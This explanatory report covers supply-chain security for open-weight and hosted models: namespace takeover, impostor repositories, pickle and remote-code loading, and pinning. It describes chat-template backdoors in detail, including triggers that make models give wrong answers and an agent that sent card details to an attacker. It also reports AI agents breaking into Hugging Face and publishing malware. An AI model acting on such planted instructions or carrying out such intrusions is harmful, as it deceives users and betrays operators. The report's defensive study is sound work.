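# Model registries, dependencies and updates: securing the supply chain of deployed foundation models

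## The parts of a deployed model and who can change them

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that its developer trains on broad data and others adapt to many tasks. Most organisations that run such a model did not build it. They download its files from a public website, load them with free software that strangers wrote, and install new versions of both as they come out. These outside suppliers and delivery routes make up the model's supply chain. Securing it means being able to tell when a supplier, or someone posing as one, has delivered something other than what the user expected.

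A hypothetical insurance firm offers its customers an online assistant. The firm runs an open-weight chat model on its own servers to keep policy details in-house. "Open-weight" means that the developer lets anyone download the model's weights, the trained numbers with which it computes. The model has 27 billion weights, and the original files were too big for the firm's graphics cards, so an engineer chose a compressed version from a volunteer's account. The firm's data team then trained a small add-on to teach the model insurance vocabulary. For hard questions, the firm pays for a hosted model, which a commercial provider runs on its own machines. The assistant calls both models through a gateway library, such as LiteLLM, which provides a single way to call either one and holds the secret keys to the paid service.

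### What the firm runs

An artifact is any file or bundle that someone stores, fetches and deploys, such as a weights file or a software package. A model registry is a service that stores models under names and versions and delivers them on request. It may be public, like Hugging Face Hub, where the firm found its model, or internal to one organisation.

A dependency is a third-party component that a system needs. Many dependencies are transitive, meaning that another dependency brings them in. The engineer who installs the gateway library with one command also gets the libraries it needs, and the libraries those need, without choosing any of them.

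An update channel is the route a new version takes to a running system, together with whoever controls that route. For the gateway library, the channel runs from its maintainers through a public package index to the firm's installer. For the hosted model, the channel is entirely inside the provider's data centre, and a new version can take effect without anyone at the firm doing anything.

| Part | What it is | Who publishes it | How the firm fetches it | Who can replace it |
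|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers the model computes with | The laboratory or, here, a volunteer who converted its files | Download from a registry by account and model name | The account holder; the registry operator |
| Configuration | A short file with the model's dimensions and settings | The same account | With the weights | The same people |
| Tokenizer | Rules that cut text into numbered pieces | The same account | With the weights | The same people |
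| Chat template | A small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads | The same account | With the weights | The same people |
| Repository code | Python files that some models need in order to load | The same account | With the weights; it runs if the user or a default permits it | The same people |
| Adapter | A small set of extra weights for one task | The firm's data team; elsewhere, often another registry account | From an internal store or a separate download | Whoever controls that store or account |
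| Serving engine | The program that loads the weights and answers requests | An open-source project | From a package index or inside a container image | The project's maintainers; the index operator |
| Packages | The gateway library and all other libraries | Many separate maintainers | Through an installer, from a package index | Any of those maintainers; the index operator |
| Container image | A ready-to-start bundle of system files, engine and packages | The engine project, a hardware vendor or the firm | Download from a container registry by name and tag | Anyone who may upload under that tag; the registry operator |
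| Hosted endpoint | A network address at which a provider's model answers | The commercial provider | No download; the gateway sends each request over the network | The provider, at any time |

Anyone who steals the credentials of the people named in the last column can make the same changes they can, and the firm's administrators can change whatever the firm keeps on its own machines. The rows also differ in how many people control each part. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, write that a Hub repository can hold model files, configuration files, tokenizer files and documentation together, all open to later updates. Someone who steals the password to the volunteer's account can therefore change half the parts in the table. The packages, by contrast, have many owners who don't know each other.

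Registry operators recur in the table because they hold the files between upload and download. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it got in through a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's data processing, one in the handling of a configuration file. The intruder's code ran on a worker machine, collected cloud credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, and its checks found its container images and published packages clean. These are early findings by the affected party, published in the same week that it detected the attack, while it was still working out whether the intruder had touched customers' data. Even if they are correct, the insurance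 firm still relies on machines it cannot inspect.

Control of the operator can also change. The chipmaker NVIDIA agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. In the announcement, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised that the platform would stay open to every model builder and would not require NVIDIA hardware. Firms that vetted the operator before the sale did so under different ownership.

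### The size of the public hubs

On 1 December 2026, Hugging Face Hub held more than 3 million public models, 1 million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces (small hosted applications), according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of the company's autumn report. The Hub gained about 2 million repositories of all kinds in the first ten months of the year. In September, software that identified itself as an AI agent created roughly one in seven new repositories.

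Most downloads go to a small share of those models. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the company's figures for January to August, puts 99.2% of all downloads in 1.5% of model repositories, while 85.6% of models have had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime. An attacker who took over a popular account would reach a huge number of systems, whereas a bad file in a rarely downloaded model could stay there for years with hardly anyone looking at it.

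The popular models are also old. No model from 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded, and thirteen of the 25 dated from 2022. One of the small ones, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns sentences into lists of numbers for search engines, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, or about 85 every second. That rate comes from servers and automated test systems that fetch the model by name each time they start, rather than from people clicking a button. Each fetch could return something different from the last.

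### Four questions about one download

Engineers have three basic tools for controlling what arrives. One is a hash, a short value computed from a file's bytes that changes if any byte changes. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The full value has 64 characters, whether the input is a single word or a weights file of many gigabytes. Nobody has published a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given one.

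A signature is cryptographic proof that the holder of a key or identity approved the exact bytes of a file. The signer produces it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The check fails if even one byte of the file has changed since it was signed.

Pinning means asking for one exact, unchangeable version instead of whatever version a name currently points to. If the firm writes a version's hash into its deployment settings, its servers will keep fetching that version until someone at the firm edits the setting, even if the volunteer uploads new files.

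People who use these tools often confuse four questions: is this the item I asked for, is it unaltered, who made it, and is it safe? The insurance firm's download shows how much these questions differ.

If the firm's server requests the volunteer's model from the Hub by name, it receives whatever files are in the repository of that name. These may not be the files the engineer tested in the spring, because the volunteer may have uploaded new ones since, and a new owner can sometimes take over an abandoned account name. The engineer may also have chosen the wrong model, because some attackers publish models under names that are easy to mistake for those of popular ones.

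To check whether the files have changed, the firm computes their hash and compares it with the one it recorded during testing. A match means they have not changed, provided that the recorded hash came from a source the attacker could not alter. If the engineer copied it from the same web page as the file, whoever controls the page could have changed both. A match also does not identify who made the files, because an impostor's files will match the impostor's own hash.

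A signature helps identify who produced a model's files. If the volunteer signs the files and the firm already has the volunteer's public key, the firm can verify that the holder of the matching private key approved these bytes. But a thief may hold that key, or the volunteer may have unknowingly converted a model that someone else had already tampered with. A signature also doesn't show that a model is safe, since even a reputable laboratory with secure keys can release a model that gives bad advice about flood insurance. The firm has to judge safety by testing how the model behaves in a particular use.

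That judgement depends on the earlier answers, because a month of careful testing covers only the files the firm tested. A good result no longer applies once a server fetches different files.

Developers often seem to use models without checking where they came from. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) took 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security company's public database had flagged as unsafe and searched for their names in open-source code on GitHub. They found 3,757 of them, or 22.1%, in at least one project, with more than 21,000 mentions across more than 5,000 repositories. They then looked for recurring patterns in the Python code around those names. None of the patterns included a check of where the model came from or a step to make it safe. Developers either relied on the loading library's default protections or switched them off. The method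 finds only recurring patterns, so it would miss a rare project that took more care, and a company may check files in an internal registry before its application code loads them. A scanner's flag also doesn't prove that there was an attack. Even so, the number of projects that name publicly flagged models is striking.

One of the flagged models is a small sentiment classifier with over 655,000 downloads. It was flagged because it uses a file format that can run code on loading. Nguyen and colleagues traced it to 449 code repositories, 24 models that other people had fine-tuned from it and 82 Spaces. Five repositories shipped it inside container images meant for production. A firm that installs one of those images runs the classifier without having chosen it, and so never asks the first question.

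### What can go wrong

A bad part can do three different kinds of damage, and a defence against one may do nothing about the others.

The first is code that runs on the host, the firm's own server, with the same rights as the serving engine. It can read customers' messages, copy the provider's keys out of the gateway and try to reach other machines, roughly as happened in the intrusion at Hugging Face. Packages, engines, container images and repository code are programs, so any of them can run code on the host. Weights can too if the publisher stored them in pickle, Python's object storage format, which can run code when a file is loaded.

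A change to the weights, the adapter or the chat template can alter a model's behaviour without any foreign code. For example, the assistant might start telling customers that their policies exclude water damage when the policies cover it, or do so only when a message contains a certain phrase. Security software that watches the server for strange processes and connections would not detect this, because the engine runs as usual. The database behind the study of flagged models has a separate category for such cases: hidden changes to a model's architecture that distort its output when a trigger appears. Its other two categories, code that runs on loading and unsafe operations that start while the model is working, mostly concern damage to the host.

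These two harms are harder to separate when a model can use tools. If the firm lets the assistant issue refunds, an altered model can use that permission to refund the wrong people, without any malicious code.

The remaining harm is loss of availability, which often happens without an attacker. The volunteer deletes the account, a new package version stops the engine from starting, or a provider withdraws a hosted model. Hugging Face had a similar problem during its July investigation. Its staff first sent the attacker's logs to commercial hosted models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. The team then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Keeping a copy of every part protects well against this kind of loss, but the copies don't receive outside fixes automatically. A firm that keeps them too long will be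 running flaws that others have already fixed.

### How a model differs from a library

Most of the available defences come from ordinary software, where the typical dependency is a library, and they suit models poorly in some respects. An engineer can compare two versions of a library and read the lines that changed. Code that sends passwords to an unknown address may be well disguised, but a competent reader can find it. A weights file cannot be read this way. If someone trains the firm's model a little further, many of its 27 billion numbers may shift slightly, and a comparison will show that they changed but not what the changes are for. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) lists opaque internals, learned behaviour and less standardised releases among the ways models differ from libraries. A reviewer has to question the model and check its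 answers, which can cover only a sample of its behaviour.

Projects also change their models less often than their libraries. Banyongrakkul and colleagues compared successive releases of 323 open-source projects and found a change of model in 406 of 2,814 release-to-release steps, about a third as often as a change of library. Developers tended to add models without removing the old ones, and in some cases they added a second model only to test the first. They documented model changes less routinely than library changes, but gave a reason more often when they did. The count covers models that a project added, removed or replaced. It doesn't include new weights that a publisher uploads under an unchanged name, so the models may have changed more often than the count shows. Private companies may manage their models more carefully than these public projects do, but a firm that keeps adding models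 without removing old ones could, after a few years, be running several that nobody has checked since they were installed.

The weights are also very large. At two bytes per weight, a common storage format, the firm's model takes up 54 gigabytes in its original form. The largest open model of 2026, as of August, had 2.78 trillion weights, which would take up more than 5,500 gigabytes in the same format. Many teams leave files this large out of their container images and have each server download the weights when it starts. So even if the firm has checked and pinned an image, that image can load weights the firm has neither checked nor pinned.

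Size is also why third parties convert so many models. Quantisation rounds each weight to fewer bits, and going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the firm's model from 54 gigabytes to about 13.5. Laboratories leave most of this work to others. By August 2026 the Hub held 28,531 conversions of Alibaba's Qwen models into GGUF, a file format popular for running models on modest hardware, and according to The AI Wire the Qwen team itself had published 54 of them. According to Constellation Research, the same Hugging Face report ranks Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantised models, as the third-largest source of derived models on the Hub, behind Qwen and Google.

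Conversion breaks the link to the original, a problem with no close parallel when a firm installs a library straight from its maintainers. Rounding changes almost the whole file, so no hash or signature from the laboratory can match the volunteer's version, even when the volunteer has done everything correctly. To check the work, the firm would have to download the original, repeat the conversion with the same tool and settings, and compare the results. It could then just as well deploy its own conversion instead of the volunteer's.

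## Model names, versions and pinning

If the firm keeps the volunteer's version, its deployment settings will identify the model by a short name in the form `Author/ModelName`. Each server must use that name to fetch 13.5 gigabytes of files when it starts. Two servers with identical settings that start a month apart may load different models if the name has come to refer to different files in between.

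### How a name becomes a set of files

The part of a model's name before the slash is the namespace, which identifies the account or organisation that publishes it. Only one account can hold a given namespace at a time. The part after the slash identifies one of that account's repositories. Hugging Face Hub keeps models in Git, a system that programmers use to record past states of their code. Each recorded state is a revision, identified by a commit hash. Git computes this 40-character string from the files, the publisher's note and date, and the hash of the previous revision. Changing a file therefore creates a new revision with a new hash, but the old hash still refers to the old files.

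Git also lets people refer to a revision by a label instead of its 40-character hash. A branch is a label that moves to the newest revision with each upload, and the default branch on the Hub is `main`. A tag is a label, such as `v1.0`, that a publisher attaches to one revision. Tags usually stay on the same revision, but only by convention, since the owner can delete a tag and attach the same label to another revision.

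A request for a model goes through these steps:

1. The loading library sends the Hub the model's name and the revision it wants. If the firm's code gives no revision, the library asks for `main`, according to Hugging Face's *Cache-system reference*.
2. The Hub looks for a repository under that name. If the owner has renamed or transferred it, the Hub redirects the request to the new address and the library follows.
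3. The Hub looks up the commit hash that the label points to at that moment and sends it back.
4. The library checks its cache, a folder on the server's disk that holds earlier downloads, and fetches only the files it lacks.

According to Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache*, that folder has one subfolder for each revision and a text file for each label, containing the commit hash the label last pointed to. To find a cached copy of `main`, the library first reads the text file for `main`. If the code gives a full commit hash, the library goes straight to the matching subfolder.

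A model can change even when the firm has a cached copy. If the publisher has updated a file and the firm's code requests the latest version, the library downloads the new file and keeps the old one, according to Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system*. A server that is cut off from the network can only use the revision it last downloaded. A server that starts from a fresh container often has no cache, so it downloads the current version from the Hub.

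### When a name changes hands

Saraf and Balassiano (2025), security researchers at Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* how a stranger could take over a model name that other people's software still used. When an owner deleted an account on the Hub, anyone could register its namespace. The new owner could then create a repository with the old model's name and receive every request that still used it.

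The effect on users depends on what the old owner did with the models. If the volunteer deletes the account with the models still in it, the firm's requests fail with a 404 "not found" error. The outage gives the firm a chance to react before someone else registers the name.

If the volunteer transfers the models to another account before deleting the old one, as a company might after a merger, the Hub redirects requests for the old name to the new address (HTTP 307). Downloads keep working, so the firm has no reason to update its settings. But if a stranger registers the old namespace and creates a repository with the same model name, that repository takes precedence over the redirect. The firm's next request then returns the stranger's files, with no outage to alert the firm to the change.

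GitHub has a similar rule. Its *Renaming a repository* warns owners not to reuse an old name, because doing so breaks the redirect from that name to the renamed repository. GitHub doesn't redirect calls to actions, the ready-made build steps that projects run by name. If an action's repository is renamed, any workflow that still uses the old name fails with an error. This is less convenient than a redirect, but it forces the people who depend on the old name to look at what they are calling.

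Saraf and Balassiano tested the takeover on two large cloud platforms. Google's Vertex AI lets customers deploy models from Hugging Face and marks those it has verified as deployable with a green check. Several models still had the mark although their authors' accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered one of the abandoned account names and uploaded a model under the original model's name, with code that opened a connection back to their own computers. When Vertex AI deployed it, they gained access to the dedicated container that served the model, which had limited reach into the rest of Google's cloud. They did the same on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and obtained the serving endpoint's permissions, which gave them initial access to the customer's Azure environment. They removed the harmful code after each demonstration.

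Google learned of the problem in February 2025 and now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared. It marks them "verification unsuccessful", which prevents customers from deploying them. Unit 42 also reported the problem to Microsoft and Hugging Face, but it describes no fix by either company and concludes that the risk remains. Google's scan protects only people who deploy through Vertex AI. Unit 42 found vulnerable models on Kaggle, another Google platform, and vulnerable names in thousands of open-source projects on GitHub, sometimes as the default value of a setting that users may never check.

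The researchers carried out all the takeovers themselves, so the article shows that the method worked, but not that criminals were using it. The check mark on Vertex AI is still a useful warning. Google had verified a model, but customers received whatever was at that model's name on the day they deployed it.

### Names that were wrong from the start

In a namespace takeover, an attacker gains control of the name a firm correctly uses for a model. More often, someone picks the wrong name. Attackers encourage this mistake by typosquatting, which means registering a name that people will confuse with a well-known one. In impersonation, they also copy the real publisher's page.

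A fake version of Privacy Filter, a model that OpenAI had released, combined both in May 2026. HiddenLayer, the security company that found it, described the case in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The fake's description copied OpenAI's almost word for word, including the link to the real documentation. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script. On Windows, this script installed a program that stole browser passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

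The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. All but ten of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names in one of two patterns that looked machine-made, such as a first name and surname followed by three digits. The download count therefore can't be used to estimate the number of victims. The count still helped the attacker, because many people treat a high place on the list as a sign that others have already tried a model.

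A second campaign, in the autumn, targeted servers with graphics cards. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) summarises a technical report by the company Pluto Security, which found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts. The repositories were disguised as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2 models. The most popular one, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained no model. If a user allowed the loading library to run Python code from the repository, a script installed a hidden program that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker.

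That repository had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, though Pluto Security cautioned that this is not a count of infected servers. Better evidence that the attack reached real machines comes from the attacker's main wallet, which had received about $5,000, and from nine computers, apparently in one cluster, that the researchers saw start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later. Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the first accounts after complaints, but 19 new repositories appeared within days.

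Fakes like these are becoming easier to make. On 24 November 2026 an AI agent published a supposed fine-tuned Llama model whose files were a program for stealing credentials, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a news account of research by the security company JFrog. The agent tested the program on its own machine and exposed its own keys. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published another fake. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog saw no sign of a real victim.

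Code can also contact the Hugging Face Hub when the developer meant to load a local model. The function that loads models from the Hub also accepts local folders, and `checkpoints/some-model` could be either. If the folder is missing, perhaps because a colleague shared the code without the model, the library may look for an account named "checkpoints" on the Hub. *AI Model Confusion*, by the security company Checkmarx, describes finding this problem in an official code sample from a Fortune 500 company, which fixed it within a day. Checkmarx registered "checkpoints" and several similar names to keep them from attackers, and Hugging Face briefly locked its account for doing so. Other people already held names such as "pretrained" and "output", but Checkmarx found nothing malicious under them.

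Developers can avoid the confusion by writing `./checkpoints/some-model`, which can only mean a local folder, or by setting the library to use local files only.

### A loading call before and after pinning

Pinning takes one extra argument. The example below uses a Google text-summarisation model and a commit hash from Hugging Face's download guide.

```python
# Before: whatever "main" points to today
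model = AutoModelForSeq2SeqLM.from_pretrained(
    "google/pegasus-xsum"
)

# After: one fixed revision
model = AutoModelForSeq2SeqLM.from_pretrained(
    "google/pegasus-xsum",
    revision="4d33b01d79672f27f001f6abade33f22d993b151",
)
```

The commit hash has to be the full 40 characters; Git's seven-character short form doesn't work. The `revision` argument also accepts branches and tags, so `revision="v1.0"` looks like a pin but loads a different commit if the publisher moves the tag. The tokenizer usually loads through a separate call, which needs its own `revision`.

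Pinning works well against namespace takeovers. A stranger who registers the volunteer's old name and uploads a different model creates a new revision with a new hash. The firm's server requests the old hash, which the repository doesn't have, so the request fails. If the stranger also uploads the full original history as a disguise, the old hash still retrieves the original files.

Pinning does not prevent impersonation, because an engineer who has mistaken the impostor for OpenAI will pin the impostor's revision. It also helps little when a local folder is missing, because a developer who believes the model name refers to a folder on disk has no commit hash to specify.

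### What a pin leaves open

A pinned revision may already be malicious. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on the Hub and found five malicious models in GGUF, the format of many volunteer conversions. Two of them came from an account named Mir2k, whose owner had hidden a Windows remote-control program at the end of each model file, where loading software never reads. On 26 November 2026 the owner replaced the chat templates with ones that made the models open their answers with a command that would unpack and start the hidden program if the user ran it.

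A user who followed `main` would have received the new template at the next download. A user who had pinned an earlier revision would not have received it, but still had the hidden program on disk. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) notes that downloads from before 26 November contain the program without the trigger. A user who pinned the revision of 26 November would have kept both the program and the trigger. Ordinary use of the model before that date would probably have raised no suspicion, since the hidden bytes did not affect its answers.

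Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but this didn't delete the copies people had already downloaded. A server with a pinned revision in its cache may go on loading it. Hashes also let people recognise a bad file wherever it turns up. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) compared the SHA-256 hash of one of the malicious files with the hash listed for a model on Ollama, another public registry. The two matched, although the model on Ollama had a different name. It was still available, with 173 downloads.

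A pin can also fail to cover code that comes from outside the repository. The script in the fake Privacy Filter fetched its commands from a public text-sharing site, so the attacker could change what the script did without editing the repository. Pinning to a commit hash would have kept the script the same but would not have stopped the attacker from changing the commands.

Something similar could happen with a model that contained no code of its own. NVD's *CVE-2026-4372 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes a weakness in Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for loading models. An attacker could put the name of another repository into one field of a model's configuration file, and the library would download Python code from that repository and run it with the user's full privileges. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace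 Transformers via Config Injection* adds that this happened even when the user had forbidden code from model repositories. Pinning the model would have kept the configuration file from changing, but not the contents of the repository it named.

Some models keep their code in a separate repository from their weights for legitimate reasons. Transformers has a `code_revision` setting for pinning that code, and a firm that pins only the weights may overlook it.

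The same flaw shows the risk of staying on an old version. Pluto Security says the flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x of the library on machines that also had the add-on package kernels, while the government entry lists every version before 5.3.0. The vulnerable code first shipped on 29 August 2025 and the fix on 4 March 2026. A firm that pinned the library at 5.2 and never updated the pin would still have the flaw today. Model repositories also need fixes, for example when a publisher corrects a faulty chat template. A pin blocks these fixes as well as attacks, so someone has to watch for new revisions and decide whether to update the pin.

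Finally, the revision can disappear. If the volunteer deletes the repository, a server with a cached copy can continue, but a new server gets an error, because a pin identifies a file without storing it. Unit 42 therefore recommends that firms also copy important models to storage they control. An engineer trying to fix a broken service may respond to an error about an unknown revision by simply deleting the `revision` argument. If a stranger has taken over the name in the meantime, deleting the argument allows the attack to succeed.

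### Does a pinned hash remove the need to trust the registry?

Pinning a model's hash is meant to expose any substitution, because the substitute would have a different hash. This removes a firm's need to trust the registry only if four conditions hold.

1. **No two sets of files have the same hash.** This is nearly true. The Hub identifies large files by SHA-256, but small files and commits by SHA-1, an older method. In 2017 researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI made two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. They had to construct both files themselves, so the result doesn't let an outsider imitate an existing revision. A dishonest publisher could in principle prepare a harmless and a harmful version together, although Git now checks for traces of the known attack.
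2. **The firm got the hash from a source that the registry could not influence.** Engineers normally copy it from the model's page on the Hub, which the registry controls. If the laboratory also publishes the hash on its own website, the firm can compare the two, but a volunteer's conversion rarely has a second source.
3. **The server recomputes the hash and rejects files that don't match.** This is where the argument is weakest. The cache stores each file under an identifier that the Hub supplied, and the lookup procedure in Hugging Face's documentation goes by names and has no step that recomputes anything. To check a commit hash, the server would need Git's records for the whole revision, which a full Git copy of the repository includes and a download of individual files does not. In an ordinary loading call, then, the commit hash tells the Hub which revision to send, and the server relies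 on the Hub to send the right one.
4. **The hash covers everything that affects the system.** It doesn't if the model brings in code from a second repository or a text-sharing site, and it never covers the library that loads the model.

Specifying a commit hash in the loading call is a good defence against changes by the publisher or a new owner of the name, as long as the Hub works correctly. It is much weaker against someone who controls the Hub.

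The firm can close most of that gap with little effort if it records SHA-256 hashes of the files it tested and has each server check its files against that list before loading them. A dishonest registry could still refuse to deliver the model or hide a newer, repaired revision, but it could not swap the files unnoticed. When Hugging Face said in July that it had found no tampering with public models, a firm with such a list could have checked this for its own model within minutes.

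## Model files that can run code or add instructions

A pinned revision and a list of hashes ensure that the firm's servers load the same files every time. The safety of those files depends partly on their format, because some formats let a publisher include code or instructions along with the model weights.

A model repository can contain programs as well as weights, sometimes in the same file, although most people think of a model as data. The weights are data, a very long list of numbers, and the program that reads them determines how they are used. Including a program in the repository lets its author also choose what the computer does, just as the author of a spreadsheet macro can make it email a list of customers' addresses to someone.

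The harm such a program can do depends on the software that runs it. A pickle file or a Python file can normally do anything the serving engine's account can do, such as copying keys. A chat template should only be able to produce text, though that text can change what the model tells a customer.

### Pickle files

PyTorch, the library most developers use to train models, has traditionally saved weights in Python's pickle format. A pickle file is a list of instructions for a small interpreter built into Python. Most of the instructions build data such as numbers, text and lists, but one looks up a function by name, and another calls it with arguments from the file.

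Python needs these last two because it can't save some objects as plain values. To save the date 5 December 2026, it writes the name of its date type and four bytes that encode the year, month and day. When someone loads the file, the interpreter calls the date type with those bytes to recreate the date. PyTorch rebuilds tensors, the tables of numbers that hold a model's weights, in much the same way.

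The ordinary pickle interpreter calls any function named in the file. An attacker can name one that runs a system command, and the command will run while the model loads, before anyone uses it. The file can also contain working weights, so the model may then start normally. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found real pickle models that stole credentials or gave an attacker remote control of a machine.

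PyTorch addresses this with a setting called `weights_only`, which makes it read the file with its own restricted interpreter. The interpreter permits only a short list of functions and types: those that rebuild tensors, and ordinary containers such as lists. If the file names anything else, loading stops with an error. The setting has been on by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025.

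Developers can still switch off `weights_only`, and some do, because older files often hold other objects besides weights. The restricted interpreter also had a serious flaw in PyTorch versions up to 2.5.1 that let a specially made file run code even with the setting on. Version 2.6 fixed this, but firms that used the setting without updating PyTorch were still exposed. Other Python libraries also use pickle, and PyTorch's setting doesn't affect them.

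### Python files in the repository

Hugging Face's Transformers library contains the code for a large number of known model designs. If a laboratory invents a new way for the model to keep track of word order, for instance, the library can't run the model until someone adds the code for it. The laboratory can avoid the wait by putting its own Python files in the model's repository. Loading then takes these steps:

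1. The library downloads the model's configuration file.
2. A field in that file, `auto_map`, says which Python files contain the model's code.
3. The library checks the setting `trust_remote_code`. If it is off, which is the default, the library refuses to run the files.
4. If it is on, the library downloads the files and imports them. Python runs a file as it imports it, so the publisher's code can run before the library reads any weights.

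The setting doesn't limit what the code may do once it runs. It allows or blocks everything in the repository together, and if the firm hasn't pinned a revision, it can also allow code that the publisher writes later.

Siddiq and colleagues counted how many repositories contain such code on five public hubs.

| Hub | Share with custom code | Repositories with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
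| Hugging Face | 1.7% | 36,697 | about 2.1 million |
| OpenCSG | 3.2% | 6,165 | about 193,000 |
| ModelScope | 4.6% | 3,193 | about 69,000 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |

These are shares of repositories, not downloads, so they don't show how often people run custom code. One popular model may matter more than thousands of rarely used ones, and the study's example of a model with custom code is DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open models of 2025. The shares may be slightly high because the researchers included any repository with certain file names, even if the model didn't need those files to load. The two hubs at 100% are tiny collections built around code.

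The researchers then found that 67,009 of the 128,487 Python files in these repositories could run while a model loads. They searched those files with four automated tools, and the results are better evidence of careless programming than of attacks. On Hugging Face, the tool Bandit reported problems in 7.7% of the repositories with custom code, but about 78% of its warnings concerned `assert`, a common and mostly harmless way to check an assumption. YARA, which searches for known signs of malware, matched 7% of the repositories, but more than four-fifths of those matches were to a signature for a 3D graphics format.

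Bandit flagged 3,803 places in the Hugging Face code that download something else from the Hub unsafely, typically without a fixed revision. Pinning the repository would not fix the version of what they download.

Many users also misunderstand the `trust_remote_code` setting. In 612 discussions and code changes on developer sites, Siddiq and colleagues found that some people thought it only let the library read a model's description, and others confused it with pinning a revision. As of October 2025, none of the five hubs provided a full sandbox (an enclosed environment that limits what a program can reach) for custom code during loading.

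### Chat templates

A chat model reads one continuous text, but the firm's application stores a conversation as a list of messages. Each message has a label: "system" for the firm's standing instructions, "user" for the customer and "assistant" for the model. The chat template turns this list into text and adds the markers that the model learned in training. Most publishers write templates in Jinja2, a small programming language with conditions and loops.

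Suppose a customer asks whether a policy covers a burst pipe. A normal template writes out the firm's instructions, a marker that opens the user's turn, the question, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. A poisoned template could also check for the word "pipe" and, if it appears, add an instruction to deny cover for water damage. The customer would see only the question and the wrong answer. An engineer reading the application's chat log would see the same, because the serving engine adds the instruction after the application sends the messages.

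Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested how reliably this works. They changed the templates, but not the weights, of 18 open-weight models from seven families. Each model answered 500 factual questions in each of four conditions, using the original or poisoned template with or without the trigger phrase "please answer precisely". When the phrase was present, the poisoned template added an instruction to give plausible but incorrect answers.

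Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when both the poisoned template and the trigger were present. With only one of them, it stayed within about two percentage points of normal. The wrong answers were also hard to spot. For example, when asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had originally planned for him, the model with the poisoned template confidently answered medicine instead of the priesthood.

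In another test, the added instruction was to include a web address chosen by the attacker. The models included it in about 90% of triggered answers when instructed to show it openly, 81% when instructed to hide it in a comment and 67% when instructed to encode it. They never included it without the trigger.

Fogel and colleagues repeated the tests on three of the 18 models using the llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang serving engines. The success rates differed by less than 5% on average. This is expected because every engine ran the same template before the model processed any text.

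The consequences are worse if the model can act. The researchers put a poisoned model behind browser-use, an open-source agent that operates a web browser, and asked it to buy two items in a mock shop. The template was set to trigger when a payment form appeared. In all four triggered trials, the agent sent the card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as usual. In three trials that never reached the payment form, it sent nothing. This was a small test, but larger tests on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, also showed an effect. Two models carried out the attacker's task in 61% and 69% of triggered runs. A third, Qwen3-8B, did so in 19%, often because it kept to the user's task or reached its length limit while reasoning.

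A defence that marks outside text as untrusted made no measurable difference on AgentDojo. Such defences look for instructions in emails, web pages and other material the agent reads, but the template puts its instruction alongside the operator's. Of three other defences tested on a second set of tasks, only one clearly reduced the attack's success on the most vulnerable model, and it also left that agent unable to complete any ordinary task.

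The attack works because the model follows an instruction placed where the operator's instructions normally go, so it requires no weakness in the model. *BadTemplate* (2026), a second study of the same attack, tested six open models and three closed ones. Only the provider can change a closed model's template, so for those models the study put the harmful instruction in the system message and treated the two methods as equivalent. Both studies therefore largely measure how well models obey system messages, and better models may be more exposed. The security problem is that a volunteer who converts a model can write part of the system message for everyone who uses the converted version.

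Testing is a poor way to find a poisoned template. Without the trigger, the original and poisoned versions produce identical text, so the firm could ask thousands of ordinary questions without detecting the change. Reading the template is much more promising. Fogel and colleagues added fewer than ten lines, and they published a tool that extracts the template from a GGUF file and compares it with the laboratory's original.

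They worry that this comparison would raise too many false alarms at scale, since many organisations change their templates for good reasons. That is a problem for a registry that checks every upload automatically, but much less so for the insurance firm, which runs a handful of models and can approve each template once. Most serving engines also let the operator supply a template separately, so the firm can use the one from the laboratory's own repository and ignore the volunteer's version.

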